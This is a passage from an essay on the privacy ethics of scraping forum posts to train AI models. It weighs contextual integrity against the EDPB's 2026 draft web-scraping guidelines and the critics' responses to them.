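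Contextual integrity also gives a reason to treat a forum owner's refusal differently from its permission. A post reaches the crawler through the forum's server, so the owner takes part in the flow and can set a condition on it. If the owner refuses, the developer lacks one of the permissions it needs, but if the owner agrees or says nothing, the developer still has to consider the members' norms. A hospital can similarly refuse to hand over its records for research, but its agreement does not replace the patients' agreement.

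This approach will leave out some people who would gladly contribute. They can publish somewhere more open or give their text directly to a developer, but a person whose text was used to train a model against their wishes has no comparable remedy.

Hinfey's strongest objection concerns competition. A large platform can block every outside crawler while training its own models on its users' posts or selling the posts to a partner. Its robots.txt file would protect its business but not its users' privacy. Archives and academic researchers may lose access too, as defenders of open access to the web have warned. Contextual integrity gives the platform no special right to train on the posts. It would have to justify the new use to its users just as an outsider would, and a curator offered a licence for the posts should ask what those users were told.

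### What European regulators propose

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. In July 2026 it adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft covers private companies that scrape the web for training data or reuse a dataset that someone else scraped.

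Many of its recommendations match what a source review would require. Before collection, the developer should set precise criteria and consider using synthetic data instead of personal data. It should exclude types of site that hold a lot of sensitive information, such as social networks used mainly by minors, and sites that clearly oppose scraping through robots.txt, a CAPTCHA or similar measures. During and after collection, it should filter out details with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers, and anonymise the rest where feasible. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Caught in the web*, expects the exclusions to be hard to apply in practice.

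The EDPB also considers it good practice to publish a searchable list of the scraped pages with their collection dates. It says a developer that obtains a dataset from someone else should explain the conditions under which the personal data was collected. These records would be similar to the gardening forum's, but would leave out the most useful entry, the writers' intended audience.

Health information gets much stronger protection, because the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing it. The EDPB accepts that a crawler may collect some by accident, and suggests that a court ruling about search engines could excuse this under strict conditions. The developer would have to try to avoid collecting such data, delete any it found, test whether people could extract it from the model, and keep monitoring the output. A developer that knowingly crawled the support forum could hardly claim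 that it collected the woman's post by accident.

The draft gives less protection to people whose troubles fall outside the GDPR's special categories. A member of the gardening forum who wrote about debts would have to rely mainly on the "balancing test", in which the developer weighs its interests against those of the people in the data. Those people's reasonable expectations, the type of website and whether it blocks crawlers all count in this test. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB thinks people who make something visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it. This is a milder form of the public/private binary, and it would weaken the gardener's case even though the forum's regulars had a custom of not quoting one another.

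In two of the EDPB's examples, what users can reasonably expect depends on the platform. In one, a content-sharing site is open to all, has no rules against scraping and tells its users that others may scrape it. The EDPB concludes that users can reasonably expect developers to train on what they upload. In the other, the site uses robots.txt and a CAPTCHA and states that it does not allow AI training, so users cannot reasonably expect it. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons reads the draft as favouring platforms that have been open with users about how they may use content.

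The first example treats an expectation as a prediction, whereas the test under contextual integrity would be whether users accept the practice as legitimate. The EDPB partly recognises this difference elsewhere in the draft, where it says that informing people does not by itself make a use reasonably expected. As a second safeguard, the draft requires the developer to show that it needs the data. This requirement resembles Noah Apthorpe's proposal to combine contextual integrity with data minimization, which Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise.

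The EDPB is more cautious about consent, saying that neither posting information on an open page nor lacking a robots.txt file amounts to consent to scraping. It also suggests that developers keep a list of people who object, so that crawlers can skip their posts. This would suit a novelist who publishes under her own name. But the woman on the support forum, who has not told her husband which nickname is hers, would have to tell an AI company to get on the list.

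### Objections from both sides

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, urged the EDPB in October 2026 to say more firmly when scraping for AI training is illegal, which in EPIC's view is nearly always. EPIC also criticised the draft for leaving out companies that scrape data to sell but do not train models themselves. The recommendations about what to do before scraping would not apply to these companies, although they decide what goes into many datasets.

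The second criticism is persuasive. A developer that buys a dataset has its own duties under the draft, but it may not be able to find out what a forum's members expected if the seller kept no record. The first criticism goes further than contextual integrity does, because the theory can justify training on an encyclopedia, and perhaps on the gardening forum's advice boards.

The draft also leaves out companies' use of personal data they already hold, though the GDPR applies to it. This makes Hinfey's complaint about large platforms more serious, because the EDPB would give weight to a platform's refusal to let outsiders scrape its data without discussing how the platform uses that data itself. She would prefer the EDPB to emphasise anonymisation, which depends on what the scraper does with the data rather than on who configured a server. Anonymisation would help the gardener with debts,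 but it is hard to do well when a model can identify someone from a few remarks.

Critics also disagree about what happens inside a model. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) objects that the EDPB gives developers credit for output filters, which hide personal data without removing it from the weights. CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026), a technology trade association's response to a separate set of proposed EU reforms, denies that generative models store copies of their training data. That denial is hard to reconcile with the experiments that recovered almost all of a Harry Potter novel. Privacy World is right that filters leave personal data in the weights, but filters still seem to deserve some credit when the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

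### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. In mid-November the EDPB's consultation page still had only the July draft and a short summary for developers. The summary, dated October, keeps the advice to avoid sites that block crawlers (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*).

The law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), does not expect the final guidelines before the end of 2026, and they could take much longer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern online platforms, took just over a year to go from draft to final text. The EDPB is also preparing joint guidelines with the European AI Office on how the GDPR fits with the AI Act, according to IAPP's *EDPB discusses focuses in draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*.

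Britain's regulator, the Information Commission, published expectations for developers on 8 October 2026. They are broadly similar to the EDPB's but differ on documentation and on sensitive categories such as health, as Jameson explains in *Mind the gap*. The EDPB's guidelines will not be law even when final, but national authorities generally follow them when enforcing the GDPR. Developers already have a fairly clear idea of what those authorities will ask about a dataset, but they do not yet know how much a robots.txt file will count when the person who posted had no say in it.
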